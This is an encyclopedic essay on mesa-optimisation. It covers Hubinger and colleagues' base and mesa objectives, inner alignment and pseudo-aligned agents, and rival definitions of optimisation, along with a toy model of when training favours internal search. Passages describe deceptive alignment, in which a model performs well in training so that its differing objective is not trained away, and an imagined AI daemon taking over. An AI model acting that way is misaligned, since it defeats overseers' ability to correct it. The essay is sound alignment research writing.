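# Unintended optimisation in trained AI systems: whether it is a separate risk, and how broadly to define it

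## Being optimised and doing optimisation

Unintended optimisation is optimisation that a trained AI system performs although its designers never meant it to optimise anything. The idea comes from AI safety research. Engineers use training to search for a system that scores well on some measure, rather than writing its behaviour by hand. The resulting system may follow many learned rules of thumb, or it may run a search of its own for moves, sentences or plans that score well on a measure nobody wrote down. Researchers disagree about how often that happens, what should count as an instance of it, and how much it adds to the dangers of optimisation that designers wanted.

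### What training does

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit passes numbers to units in the next layer, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a network that handles images, the early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. These features emerge as training adjusts the weights, without any programmer specifying them. The network with its weights in place is called a model.

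To adjust the weights, developers need a number that says how badly the network is doing. That number is the loss. For a network that labels photographs, it might measure how far the labels are from the correct ones across a large set of examples. The standard way to lower it is gradient descent. The gradient records, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Moving all the weights the opposite way lowers the loss most steeply, so the algorithm takes a small step in that direction, measures again, and repeats:

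new θ = θ − ε ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and ε is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The rule is short, but *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the change to any single weight depends on weights across the whole network. An engineer who knows the rule therefore still knows very little about what sort of program training will produce.

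In reinforcement learning, training tries to raise a reward rather than lower a loss. The model produces an output or takes an action and receives positive or negative feedback, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is usually trained in both ways. In pre-training, it learns from enormous amounts of text, typically by predicting the next word. In post-training, developers refine it, often by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as the solution to a maths problem.

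### The bottle cap, the classifier and the planner

Training is optimisation in all these cases, but the trained network may or may not optimise too. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced terms to distinguish the two in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through a set of possibilities (outputs, plans, policies, strategies) for those that do well on some objective, and if it explicitly represents that objective. This definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, so good results alone do not make it an optimiser.

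Their first example is a bottle cap. It keeps water in the bottle very reliably, yet it compares no alternatives and has no representation of water or bottles. The person who designed it did the searching, through the possible objects that might hold water in. An image classifier is in much the same position. Training has pushed its error rate down, but in general it computes a label from the pixels and runs no search in doing so. A network that predicts the outcomes of several plans, and picks the one whose predicted outcome scores best, does count as an optimiser. Such networks exist by design: the paper cites TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent into which researchers built a tree search, and suggests that a sufficiently flexible network could learn something similar without anyone building it in. (Rival definitions, which go by a system's effects, draw the line elsewhere.)

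The bottle cap example comes from Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), which credits it to Abram Demski. Filan worried that someone might use reinforcement learning to select a controller, see it earn high reward, and deploy it, unaware that the controller was itself choosing actions by some metric that had so far tracked the reward closely. He wanted a definition of optimisation that a person could check by reading the code, before running the system. In a later review of the post, he wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had produced one.

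### Two optimisers and their objectives

If training produces a network that plans in this way, there are two optimisers. The base optimiser is the training process, usually gradient descent, which searches through possible networks. The mesa-optimiser is the network it finds, which searches through possible outputs or actions. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimiser is one level above the base optimiser and is explicitly meant to produce a good one, whereas a mesa-optimiser is one level below and arises only because running a search happens to help with the task. The term describes the whole network by the kind of algorithm it runs, and Hubinger and colleagues warn against imagining a small agent inside the network.

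Each optimiser has its own objective. The base objective is what training selects for, such as a low loss or a high reward, and the programmers specify it. The mesa-objective is the measure by which the trained model ranks its own options. No programmer specifies this objective; it was found during training and produced good scores. Once training stops, the base objective has no further influence. The model's outputs then depend on its weights and input, and any search it does uses the mesa-objective.

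A system also has a behavioural objective, the goal that an observer would infer from watching it. Formally, this is what a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, would recover. Every object trivially has a behavioural objective, since even a brick scores perfectly on "1 for doing what this brick does, 0 for anything else". The concept is useful only when behaviour is coherent enough to seem directed at something. The 2019 paper assumes that internal search is enough to produce this coherence, but says in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for it. This concession is important because the same footnote says the ultimate worry is coherent optimisation towards something unsafe, and search matters to the argument as a likely source of that.

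Making an AI system do what people want involves two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of matching the base objective to what the programmers want, and inner alignment is the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. Even with a flawless reward function, a team could end up with a model that optimises for something else, as the paper's toy example shows.

### The maze with red doors

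Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in the training mazes are red. The objective "1 for reaching something red, 0 otherwise" then gives the same score as the real one throughout training, so the reward doesn't steer gradient descent towards one over the other.

Suppose the agent is now in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If it goes to a blue door, Hubinger and colleagues call it robustly aligned. If it goes to the red objects, they call it pseudo-aligned, because its objective agreed with the base objective on past data but differs from it on new data. The agent may also wander and reach neither, but this is an ordinary failure of competence, which tends to be visible and limited, whereas a pseudo-aligned agent skilfully pursues the wrong objective.

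In an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger described a similar maze. The training mazes are small and have a green arrow at the exit, while the later mazes are larger and have the arrow somewhere in the middle. He argued that an engineer cannot tell from the agent's behaviour on the training mazes, however long they watch, whether it heads for exits or for arrows. Which one it learns to seek depends on the inductive biases of training, meaning its tendency to favour some solutions over others that score equally well. Those biases act on what is inside the network. Hubinger said he defines an optimiser by its internals for this reason, because nobody can say how likely training is to produce an optimiser without knowing what one looks like inside.

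Filan asked why developers shouldn't train the system on the conditions in which it will be used, or keep training it after release. Hubinger replied that conditions always change, if only because the date does, and that a system still in training has to act on each new input before any correction can arrive. I think this means further training fixes the agent that walks to the wrong object, provided someone notices and the mistake is reversible. Hubinger agreed, but said he was concerned with mistakes too severe for any feedback to undo.

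### Evolution as an analogy

Hubinger and colleagues use biological evolution as an example from outside computing. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in getting copies of their genes into later generations through their own offspring or relatives. Most organisms, including plants, only carry out heuristics that evolution has selected. Human brains also search for ways to reach goals, and spreading one's genes is rarely among those goals. In the environment where humans evolved, pursuing their goals had much the same effect as pursuing genetic fitness, but it no longer does. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook that retells the analogy, gives as examples contraception and the taste for sweet food, which once guided people to scarce nutrition and now causes excess weight.

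The 2019 paper says in a footnote that the real situation with evolution is more complicated, that the analogy will probably not survive close scrutiny, and that it serves to explain the concepts and is "to some extent, an existence proof". That seems right. A single case shows that selection can produce searchers whose goals differ from the criterion that selected them, but not how often gradient descent would do the same. The two processes also differ in ways that could matter. Evolution selects DNA, which shapes a brain only indirectly, while gradient descent sets the weights themselves. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope objects to a bolder inference from the comparison, that something inside an AI system will gain capabilities far faster than training can supply them, as human culture outran genetic change. The 2019 definitions do not rely on that inference.

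The analogy also supplied an earlier name. Rice, Bensinger and Bloom, in an encyclopaedia entry on mesa-optimisation, trace a similar idea to a message that Wei Dai posted in December 2003, and note that people used to speak of "inner optimizers" or "optimization daemons". Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, which probably dates from 2016, says that heavy optimisation pressure can "crystallize" a system into a new optimiser. In that usage, humans are daemons of natural selection. The article also imagines a daemon emerging in an advanced AI and taking over in order to maximise something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace the term, which they thought potentially misleading because it came from discussions about humans and evolution and had anthropomorphic connotations. Their complaint is easy to sympathise with, because it is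 hard to read the takeover story without picturing a creature in the machine, whereas their 2019 paper describes only a network running a certain algorithm.

### Two safety problems

The 2019 paper names two dangers. One is unintended optimisation, in which an advanced system could end up running a powerful search even though its programmers never wanted it to. Such a system might take extreme actions well outside its intended job to maximise its mesa-objective. The authors worry most about objectives and search procedures that carry over to the real world. They say the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimisers are very poorly understood, but they offer some hypotheses, chiefly that varied tasks and a preference for compact solutions favour search.

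The inner alignment problem arises even when nobody objects to the model searching. The model may search for the wrong thing and behave badly, although the reward function was known to be safe. In the extreme case, called deceptive alignment, a capable model scores well in training only to keep a different objective from being trained away.

The paper's later pages allow that unintended search could do harm even when its objective matches the one used in training, although the paper introduces both dangers as consequences of *pseudo-aligned* mesa-optimisers. The authors class inner alignment as a robustness problem, meaning the problem of keeping to the right objective in new conditions, but they don't class the occurrence of unintended mesa-optimisation as one. Suppose that the mesa-objective matches the base objective exactly, but the base objective is an imperfect measure of what people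 want. Inner alignment then holds, but a model that searches could still drive the imperfect measure to extremes in situations nobody had considered, where a model that follows fixed rules might have stopped at something acceptable. In that case it might be best to have no mesa-optimiser and to confine strong optimisation to the training process. The authors present this as a possibility, call their work speculative, and wrote in 2019 that the systems of the day did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers.

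### Three things that "unintended" can mean

The word "unintended" is part of the difficulty, because it can describe the fact that a system optimises at all, the objective it optimises for, or how far it goes in pursuing that objective. Hubinger and colleagues do not make this three-way distinction, which is only an aid to reading their work.

In the maze example, the programmers expect the agent to learn simple habits, such as following the left-hand wall, but it learns to compare whole routes, so the optimisation itself is a surprise. If it compares routes to red objects, its aim is a surprise too. But it might compare routes to doors, exactly as the reward specifies, and choose one that involves knocking down a wall. The objective would then be fine, and the problem would be how far the agent went to achieve it. The paper's first danger is unplanned optimisation, mainly because of the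 extreme actions that might follow, and its second is an unintended aim.

Planned optimisation can also go wrong in some of these ways. The strongest chess and Go programs in 2019 used a tree search that their engineers had deliberately written in. Nobody is surprised that such a program searches, but its search can still have a badly chosen objective or pursue a well-chosen one too far. Does unintended search create a separate danger, or the same dangers with less warning? And should a safety analysis count only internal search over an explicit objective, or any system that reliably pushes outcomes in one direction, however it works inside?

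## What counts as optimisation: rival definitions

Researchers have proposed many definitions of optimisation, which differ even on whether a thermostat counts. Some can be applied only by working out which algorithm a system runs. Others require only observing what happens around the system, provided somebody has decided which outcomes count as good. The definitions below run roughly from strictest to most permissive. The order is only rough because a definition can be broad in one respect and strict in another, as with one broad definition that excludes a working optimisation program.

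### Search, and the work of finding

Hubinger and colleagues gave the narrowest definition, under which a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally for options that score well on an explicitly represented objective. Observing a system's behaviour isn't enough to tell whether it meets this definition. For example, two networks might take the same route through every maze, one by comparing routes and the other by following memorised turns, and only the first would be an optimiser.

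Taken literally, the definition also leaves out some programs that solve optimisation problems. Suppose a program has to find the lowest point of f(x) = (x − 3)² + 1. It could try a value of x, move downhill and try again, which is clearly search. It could also differentiate the formula, set the slope, 2(x − 3), to zero and solve for x = 3. A program using the second method represents its objective explicitly and returns the best possible answer without evaluating any alternatives.

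*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the puzzles that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on, uses a looser wording that would include the algebraic program. It calls the words "optimization" and "search" ambiguous, and applies them to any algorithm that people can naturally interpret as doing significant computational work to "find" something that scores highly on an objective function. The system no longer has to store the objective or compare candidates, but someone has to judge which interpretation is natural and how much work is significant. A bottle cap still doesn't count, because it computes nothing. A giant table of good chess moves probably wouldn't count either, at least while it is in use, because whoever compiled the table had already found the moves.

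The looser wording appears in a discussion of what Demski and Garrabrant call subsystem alignment, the problem of building one agent out of parts that don't work against each other. Developers often find it easier to write a program that searches for a good translation system than to write the translation system themselves. The system the search finds may itself be an optimiser, either by accident or because engineers wanted an optimiser to solve hard problems.

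Demski and Garrabrant also explain why the inner optimiser's objective would usually differ from that of the outer search. Repeating the whole original search would be pointless, so the inner optimiser has to solve a smaller problem. Its objective will therefore tend to resemble a good heuristic, something easier to optimise that correlated with success in the cases the outer search checked. If the outer search is for ways of making pizza, the inner optimiser's objective may be kneading dough. The same difficulty arises for parts that people design deliberately. A house-building system needs a component that works on stairs, but only on stairs that belong in a house, and that component should not have to contain a second complete house-builder.

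### Selection and control

Demski (2019) objected in *Selection vs Control* that the account of mesa-optimisers dealt with only one of two kinds of optimisation. In a selection process, the system can produce any option in its search space, get feedback on how good it is, and try again. Only the final output matters. Training a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its weights is an example. A control process gets only one run. For example, a heat-seeking missile follows a single path, using its sensors to adjust its course, and each adjustment affects what it can do next.

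An observer can see the options and scoring rule of a selection process, and can compare its output with a random choice. With a controller, the observer has to decide what else could have happened, what would count as an unoptimised result, and often what the objective is.

Demski's examples range from bottle caps to chess programs. A thermostat senses that a room is too cold and turns on the heat. Real thermostats store a target temperature, but a more complicated controller could have many sensors and many kinds of correction without storing the target in any one place. He compares plants to very complex thermostats of this sort. A guided missile might predict where its target is heading, then calculate a course from a formula. If missiles do work this way, which Demski was not sure of, they have a model of the world and a represented objective but do no search, so they are not optimisers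 under the narrow definition.

A chess program falls into both groups. It is a controller during the game, because every move matters and it can't take one back. Internally, it evaluates many possible moves independently, which is selection. Demski thinks that putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build a powerful one, but that systems start to look like agents before they contain such a search.

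A controller that contains a search can succeed as a selector but fail as a controller. For example, a route planner with an old map may choose the best route on the map but send the driver to a bridge that closed last year.

Demski tried several ways to make the distinction between selection and control exact, but none satisfied him. Perfect feedback doesn't define selection, because gradient descent often works with imperfect feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. He also considered whether earlier choices change the value of later ones. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. A pull doesn't change the machines, but he still counts it as control because it wins or loses real money. The best candidate was the difference between offline algorithms, where only the end result matters, and online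 ones, where every result along the way matters. But natural selection is a clear case of selection and looks much more like an online process. He suggested that the two terms may classify ways of analysing systems rather than the systems themselves, and said he was probably still somewhat confused.

### Measuring optimisation in bits

Behind both kinds is the idea of hitting a small target in a large space, and Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, gave a way to put a number on it. List the possible outcomes, rank them by preference, and count how many are at least as good as the one that occurred:

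optimisation power in bits = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

A process that reaches the best of 1,024 possible outcomes scores 10 bits, because 1,024 = 2¹⁰. Reaching the second-best outcome scores 9 bits, because two outcomes are at least that good. Each halving of the number of outcomes at least as good as the one reached adds one bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes, which scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. When some outcomes are likelier than others, the score depends instead on the probability that chance alone would do at least as well.

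This definition doesn't require inspecting the system's internals, but it does require a preference ordering and a baseline for what would happen without optimisation. Changing either can greatly change the measured value. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody will be able to calculate exact values for the vast majority of real problems. He thought of the measure as a gold standard for judging rougher methods.

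Readers of the essay pointed out that the formula leaves out the resources a process uses, so one that tries a million options and keeps the best can get the same score as one that goes straight to the answer. They also noted that the score is unreliable evidence that an optimiser exists. If every optimiser that might be at work would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome counts against the presence of one, even though chance would produce something that good only once in 1,024 tries.

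A ranking also can't settle choices between gambles. Suppose one system reaches the best outcome half the time and the third best otherwise, while another reaches the second best 99% of the time and the fourth best otherwise. To say which did better, an analyst needs to know how much better each outcome is than the next, which a ranking doesn't show. Replacing the ranking with numerical utilities creates another problem. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) describes an earlier attempt in which adding one terrible outcome could make the score arbitrarily low, even if that outcome had no chance of happening whether or not the optimiser acted.

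### Why bottle caps score so well

The more basic problem is that things that do no searching can get enormous scores. Filan used a bottle cap as a counterexample to a family of definitions under which a system optimises for a goal if the goal is achieved better than it would be if the system were absent or its parts were randomly scrambled. A bottle cap easily meets these definitions, because water could get out of the bottle if the cap were removed or crumpled.

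The bottle cap also scores highly in bits. If, as a simplification, each water molecule would have an even chance of being inside or outside the bottle without the cap, the chance of finding 1,000 molecules all inside would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A cap that keeps them there therefore scores 1,000 bits, a hundred times as much as the process that found the best of 1,024 outcomes, and a real bottle holds far more than 1,000 molecules. Filan's second example was the human liver. A person whose liver fails will probably stop earning money, so by the same reasoning the liver is optimising that person's bank balance.

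*Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* argues that the comparison also fails in the opposite direction, by missing real optimisers. It adapts cases philosophers use to show that someone can be responsible for an act even if they could not have done otherwise. An engineering version might be a ship whose autopilot calculates a course to the harbour, with an identical autopilot ready to take over if the first breaks. If someone removes the first autopilot, the ship still arrives, so by the comparison that autopilot made no difference, even though it was calculating the course.

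Yudkowsky partly anticipated the bottle cap objection. His essay adds that people should call something an optimiser only when no better description makes the term unnecessary. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing. Similarly, "a piece of plastic that blocks a hole" completely describes the cap. The objection therefore defeats the formula used alone, but whether it defeats the formula with this extra condition depends on how precisely anyone can state the condition.

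### Basins and targets

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, kept the focus on behaviour but replaced improbability with recovery. He defined an optimising system by three conditions:

- There is a set of configurations, the basin of attraction, and from any starting point in it the system tends to evolve towards a target set.
- The target set is smaller than the basin.
- The system keeps tending towards the same target set when something disturbs it on the way.

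The definition covers the whole physical system, including whatever the optimisation acts upon, and doesn't assume that one part of it is the optimiser.

His opening example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². Starting from x = 1, the slope is −4, and with a step size of 0.001 the next guess is 1.004. If somebody changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next guess is 2.916, and the program continues back towards the square root of two. Most software would give a wrong answer or crash after interference like that. The basin has limits, though, and if somebody changes the guess to −1, the program heads for minus the square root of two.

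By this definition, a ball rolling into a valley is an optimising system. A tree is one too, because it goes on growing after somebody cuts off a branch. A building crew, together with its site and materials, also counts, because the crew rebuilds a wall that a vandal removes overnight. A satellite does not count, because a push sends it into a different orbit and it has no tendency to return. A neural network that identifies faces in a single pass does not count either.

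Flint treated optimisation as a matter of degree and suggested looking at three features. Robustness is the range of disturbances from which the system recovers. A robot that keeps pushing a ball down into a valley can get it over a barrier where gravity alone would leave it stuck, so the ball with the robot is the stronger optimising system. Duality is how far the part doing the optimising can be separated from the part it acts on, which is easy for a robot moving a vase but impossible for a tree. Retargetability is whether a tiny change would redirect the system to a different target and leave it just as effective. Altering a few memory registers might do this to a robot, but no similarly small change would make a ball roll to another part of the valley.

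The bottle cap doesn't meet the definition, for two reasons. The water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. And if a molecule gets out, the cap does nothing to bring it back. The definition also doesn't single out the liver as the optimiser, because it treats optimisation as a property of the whole system, much as orbiting is a property of a planet and its star together.

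### Who chooses the configurations?

The definition gives the right verdict on the bottle cap only because of how the analyst set up the problem. Suppose a special cap lets water molecules into a bottle but not out, and the bottle is in a sealed, humid room. Eventually nearly all the water will be inside. If the analyst lists only configurations where the water starts in the bottle, the basin and the target set are the same, so the definition isn't met. It is met if the list also includes configurations with water elsewhere in the room, even though the cap behaves the same way.

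Readers of the essay raised several versions of this objection. One version adds any number of irrelevant variables to a system's description and has the system reset them to zero at every step. The basin can then be as large as anyone likes while the target set stays the same size, so a trivial system looks like a powerful optimiser. The satellite's status also changes if the target is a wreck on the Earth's surface instead of a particular orbit, since drag will eventually bring it down. Analysts could agree to use the simplest description available, but what counts as simple may depend on the assumptions they start with. I don't think this ruins the definition, but anyone who applies it to an AI system should state the configurations and the target before judging whether the system is an optimiser.

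Two other cases seem to involve optimisation but fit poorly with a definition based on target sets. A car trying to go as fast as possible has no target set, because it could always go faster. A guard who only tries to keep a chess set in its present position, and gives up once anyone moves a piece, has a target set as large as its basin. Both cases suggest ranking outcomes rather than dividing them into targets and everything else.

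Some optimisers also don't work in steps that can go wrong and recover. The program that solved for x = 3 by algebra produces no series of improving guesses. A defender could reply that the computer still passes through a series of physical states that ends with the right answer in memory, but if somebody corrupts the formula halfway through, the program will usually print a wrong answer, because nothing in it corrects the damage. On this test, the ball in the valley is an optimising system and the program is not, even though only the program is solving an optimisation problem.

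*Defining optimization*, a page from a group working on the theory of agents, states that there is currently no generally accepted formal definition of optimisation. It allows even simple systems that settle into a stable state to count as optimisers, but treats what it calls agents as the more interesting class. This position is consistent, but it shifts much of the difficulty to defining "agent".

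### The description that predicts best

Another approach starts from how observers predict a system's behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by attributing beliefs and goals to it. People constantly predict animals and each other this way, but rarely planets. Yudkowsky's extra condition is a version of the same idea. He argued that talk of goals is worthwhile when an observer can't predict the intermediate steps in detail but can predict a narrow final result. For example, a chess beginner playing a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's next move but can confidently predict who will win.

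Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg turned the stance into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a "device" by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimises. They then use Bayes' rule to compare the two kinds of description, given the observed behaviour. Suppose the two kinds start out equally probable, and the behaviour has a probability of 0.08 under the agent descriptions taken together and 0.02 under the device descriptions. The probability that the system is an agent is then 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.02), or 80%. They tried the method on the paths of an object moving around a small grid.

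MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and Everitt, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), proposed a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness:

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, its rule for choosing, and U is the goal being tested. D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it, and |D| is the number of options. Each model policy π* is as random as possible for a given level of success at U. The formula measures how much better the best of these models predicts the system's choices than random guessing.

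For example, suppose a mouse can see whether cheese is on its left or its right. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the best model predicts every choice with near certainty, while random guessing is right half the time. The score is log₂ 1 − log₂(1/2), or 1 bit. If the mouse goes the right way three times in four, the score falls to about 0.19 bits, and if it chooses at random, the score is zero. A system whose choices have no effect on U also scores zero. When the goal is unknown, the researcher takes the highest score over a set of candidate goals. The set has to leave out made-up goals such as "do whatever this mouse does", which would give any predictable system the maximum score.

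In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues gave models a goal, measured the relevant abilities on subtasks, and tested how fully the models used those abilities towards the goal. Most did not use them fully. The test was not designed to uncover goals that nobody assigned.

Under description-based definitions, whether a system counts as an optimiser depends partly on the observer. Yudkowsky accepted this, noting that a powerful enough mind could model a human brain as moving parts and have no use for the intentional stance. In his later review of the bottle-cap post, Filan took the opposite view, that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. More data on behaviour would not settle this disagreement. If Filan is right, a network that gets excellent predictive scores through memorised responses is still not an agent.

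Past behaviour is also limited evidence of what a system will do later. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a program that should only ever print 1, where printing 0 would be a catastrophe. Among all programs of a given length L, some print 1 for an extremely long time before their first 0. To be certain that a program is safe by watching alone, an observer would have to wait longer than the longest of these delays. That wait is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. The average wait across programs of length L also outgrows every computable function, even if all but the slowest program are easy to check, because the number of programs grows only exponentially. The argument rules out a general guarantee from observation, but it concerns arbitrary programs, so it gives no reason to think that trained networks typically hide such exceptions.

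### What if search is the wrong thing to look for?

Hubinger and colleagues defined optimisation in terms of search, but conceded in the footnote mentioned earlier that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent optimisation towards something unsafe. They thought it reasonable to assume that search is sufficient, but called for further work to examine the assumption.

Demski's plants and missiles show how the danger might arise without search. If a large set of learned corrections keeps pushing events in one direction, the effect could be steady and hard to stop even though the system never compares plans. Whether this makes "mesa-optimiser" too narrow a term is a separate dispute. Search may also be insufficient for the danger. A network might run a brief search to decide which of two readings of a blurred letter fits best, then start afresh on the next letter with a different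 scoring rule. This is internal search over an explicit objective, but it doesn't give the network a lasting aim. The narrow definition therefore gives engineers something definite to look for inside a network, but it relies on an untested assumption about how search relates to the danger.

### Six cases

The table applies the definitions to six systems, and some of the verdicts are judgement calls. Developers trained the key-seeking network to open chests with keys, and it goes on gathering keys when no chests are left. The language model is hard to classify because so much depends on how people use it. When it writes a single reply, it has no obvious target to which it returns, and a different prompt leads to a different result. The same model running in a loop, where it runs code, reads the error messages and tries again, can recover from many disturbances on the way to a working program.

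| System | Internal search | Work to find a high scorer | Selection or control | Bits | Basin and target | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | Neither | Very high score | No | A plug; talk of goals adds nothing |
| Thermostat | No | Hardly any | Control | Some, if the ranking favours the set temperature | Yes, together with the heater and room | A simple device, though a goal also predicts it |
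| Key-seeking network | Unknown without looking inside | Depends on what it computes | Control, perhaps with selection inside | High, if the ranking favours keys | Yes, if it still reaches keys after someone moves it | Probably a key collector |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | Both | High, if the ranking favours wins | Yes, against opponents it can reliably beat | A player trying to win |
| Human | Yes, when planning | Yes | Both | High for many rankings | Yes, for many goals | Goals and beliefs, for most observers |
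| Language model | Unsettled | Depends on the task and what it computes | Control when it acts step by step; selection if it compares drafts | Depends on the ranking and baseline | Weak for one reply, stronger in a loop with feedback | Varies with the prompt and task |

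## Why training might produce search that nobody asked for

Gradient descent changes a network's weights according to the loss, which depends only on the network's outputs. Whether the network produces those outputs by comparing plans or by following memorised rules makes no direct difference, so training can favour search only indirectly. A network that searches might score better on the task, search might take up less room in the network, or it might be easy to reach from where training starts. Hubinger and colleagues discussed these possibilities in 2019, using theoretical arguments rather than examples because they expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. "Search" here has their narrow meaning, comparing candidates against a represented objective, except where a critic uses the word differently.

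### Doing the work in training or at run time

The argument starts from the hypothesis that reaching a given standard on a task always takes some minimum amount of optimisation. Hubinger and colleagues measure this optimisation in bits, as Yudkowsky did, but over possible policies rather than outcomes. Training can supply the bits by selecting a network with finely tuned heuristics, and the network can supply some of them itself by selecting among possible actions each time it runs.

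In tic-tac-toe, a few simple rules give perfect play, so a system can learn them in training and doesn't need to search during the game. "Risks from Learned Optimization" suggested in 2019 that many networks also relied on training in this way, because developers spent far more computation on training them than on running them. But in chess, Go and shogi, most positions in a long game are new, and the best programs relied on a tree search that engineers had written by hand. A search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to find rules that will work in every position. Training can also correct a bad rule only after it has failed, while a search can respond to an unfamiliar position straight away.

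### A model of the trade-off

Hubinger and colleagues put this reasoning into a toy model. Suppose a task comes in N different situations, each needing a completely different policy. Training applies P bits of optimisation, where P is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. When the network runs, it applies x further bits by searching. Training uses f(x) of its bits to produce a network capable of that search, which leaves P − f(x) for tuning habits. A habit tuned for one situation doesn't help in the others, so each situation gets only (P − f(x))/N bits of tuning. But the network can use its whole search on whichever situation comes up, so each situation gets the full x bits.

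The authors assume that training arrives at the value of x that gives each situation the most optimisation in total:

x* = arg max over x of [ (P − f(x))/N + x ], with f(x) ≤ P

"Arg max" means the value of x at which the expression is largest, and the condition f(x) ≤ P means that training can't use more bits than are available.

The paper does not specify f. For illustration, let P be 10,000 bits and let f(x) = x², so that each extra bit of search uses more of P than the last. The total for each situation is then 10,000/N − x²/N + x. Its slope is 1 − 2x/N, which is zero at x = N/2, so the best amount of search rises in proportion to the number of situations until x = 100, where search uses all of P.

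| Situations (N) | Search bits (x*) | Tuning bits per situation | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Search adds half a bit to a total of 5,000 bits when there are two situations, and almost any drawback of search that the model leaves out would cancel that gain. When there are 200 situations, search doubles the total, and all of the new total comes from search.

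If varied tasks make search worthwhile, engineers could discourage search by training systems on narrow tasks. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building many specialised AI services instead of one general system, and think this might remain competitive.

### Which assumptions carry the result

Readers challenged several of the assumptions when Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted the argument online as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019). One pointed out that the language model GPT-2 did well on many tasks with a single policy, predicting text. If tuning carried over perfectly, every situation would get all P − f(x) bits. With the same numbers, the total would be 10,000 − x² + x. This is largest at x = ½, where search adds a quarter of a bit however many situations there are. Most real tasks are probably between perfect carryover and none. If 100 situations fall into two families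 that each share a policy, the right value of N is 2 and search adds half a bit. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N is vague, because it depends on how finely one divides up the environment.

The model also assumes that f doesn't depend on N, on the grounds that a search algorithm looks much the same wherever it is used. A reader called this blatantly false, because many problems that are intractable in general become easy when they have a special structure, but an optimiser can exploit that structure only if knowledge of it is built in. A co-author agreed that f would vary, but expected most of the difference between environments to be in how much optimisation they need. The disagreement matters a lot, because if the number of bits needed to build the search grew in proportion to the number of situations, so that f(x) = Nx², search would again add only a quarter of a bit at each value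 of N in the table.

The shape of f also matters. A half-built search might be useless, so that training has to use 2,000 bits before the search does anything. If f(x) = 2,000 + x² for any x above zero, search is not worth having with fewer than 90 situations. At 90, the best amount of search jumps from zero to 45 bits.

Search also helps less when the training budget is larger. With P = 1,000,000 and 200 situations, the best network still gets 100 bits from search, but its total is 5,050 bits, compared with 5,000 without search. Search therefore improves performance by only 1%, whereas it doubled performance on the small budget. A limit on run-time computation, which the paper mentions in a footnote, has a similar effect. If the network can manage only 5 bits of search, then at N = 200 and the original budget it gets about 54.9 bits in total, of which about 49.9 come from tuning.

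The model also gives a bit of search the same value as a bit of tuning. One reader objected that search generalises well only if the system knows its options, what each would lead to and how good that would be. A chess program gets the exact rules from its programmers, so its search can look ahead without error. A system that has to learn how its world works may search thoroughly but rely on bad predictions. How to measure training in bits is also unclear. One suggestion was to apply Yudkowsky's formula to the possible weight settings, ranked by loss, but the result may not rise in proportion to training steps.

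So the result holds for many choices of f, but only if policies don't transfer between situations and the resources the search needs grow more slowly than the number of situations. It also assumes that training finds the best split. The "arg max" in the formula gives the best x by definition, whereas gradient descent has to reach it through small changes to the weights.

### Short programs and fixed budgets

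Training may also favour search because a search procedure can be a very compact way to store a complicated policy. Hubinger and colleagues expect nearly all training methods to favour simple solutions to some extent, either because engineers penalise complicated weights or because simple functions are easier for networks to fit.

Their example is a single long maze. Suppose the route passes 5,000 junctions with two exits each. A list of turns takes 5,000 bits, while a general path-finding program might take 2,000 (the numbers are only for illustration). A training method that favoured short programs would produce the path-finder, which could then solve every other maze as well, although the training data contained only one. The training data therefore need not be varied if the method favours short programs strongly enough. But the task does need some structure that a short program can exploit,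 which a task such as learning random labels lacks.

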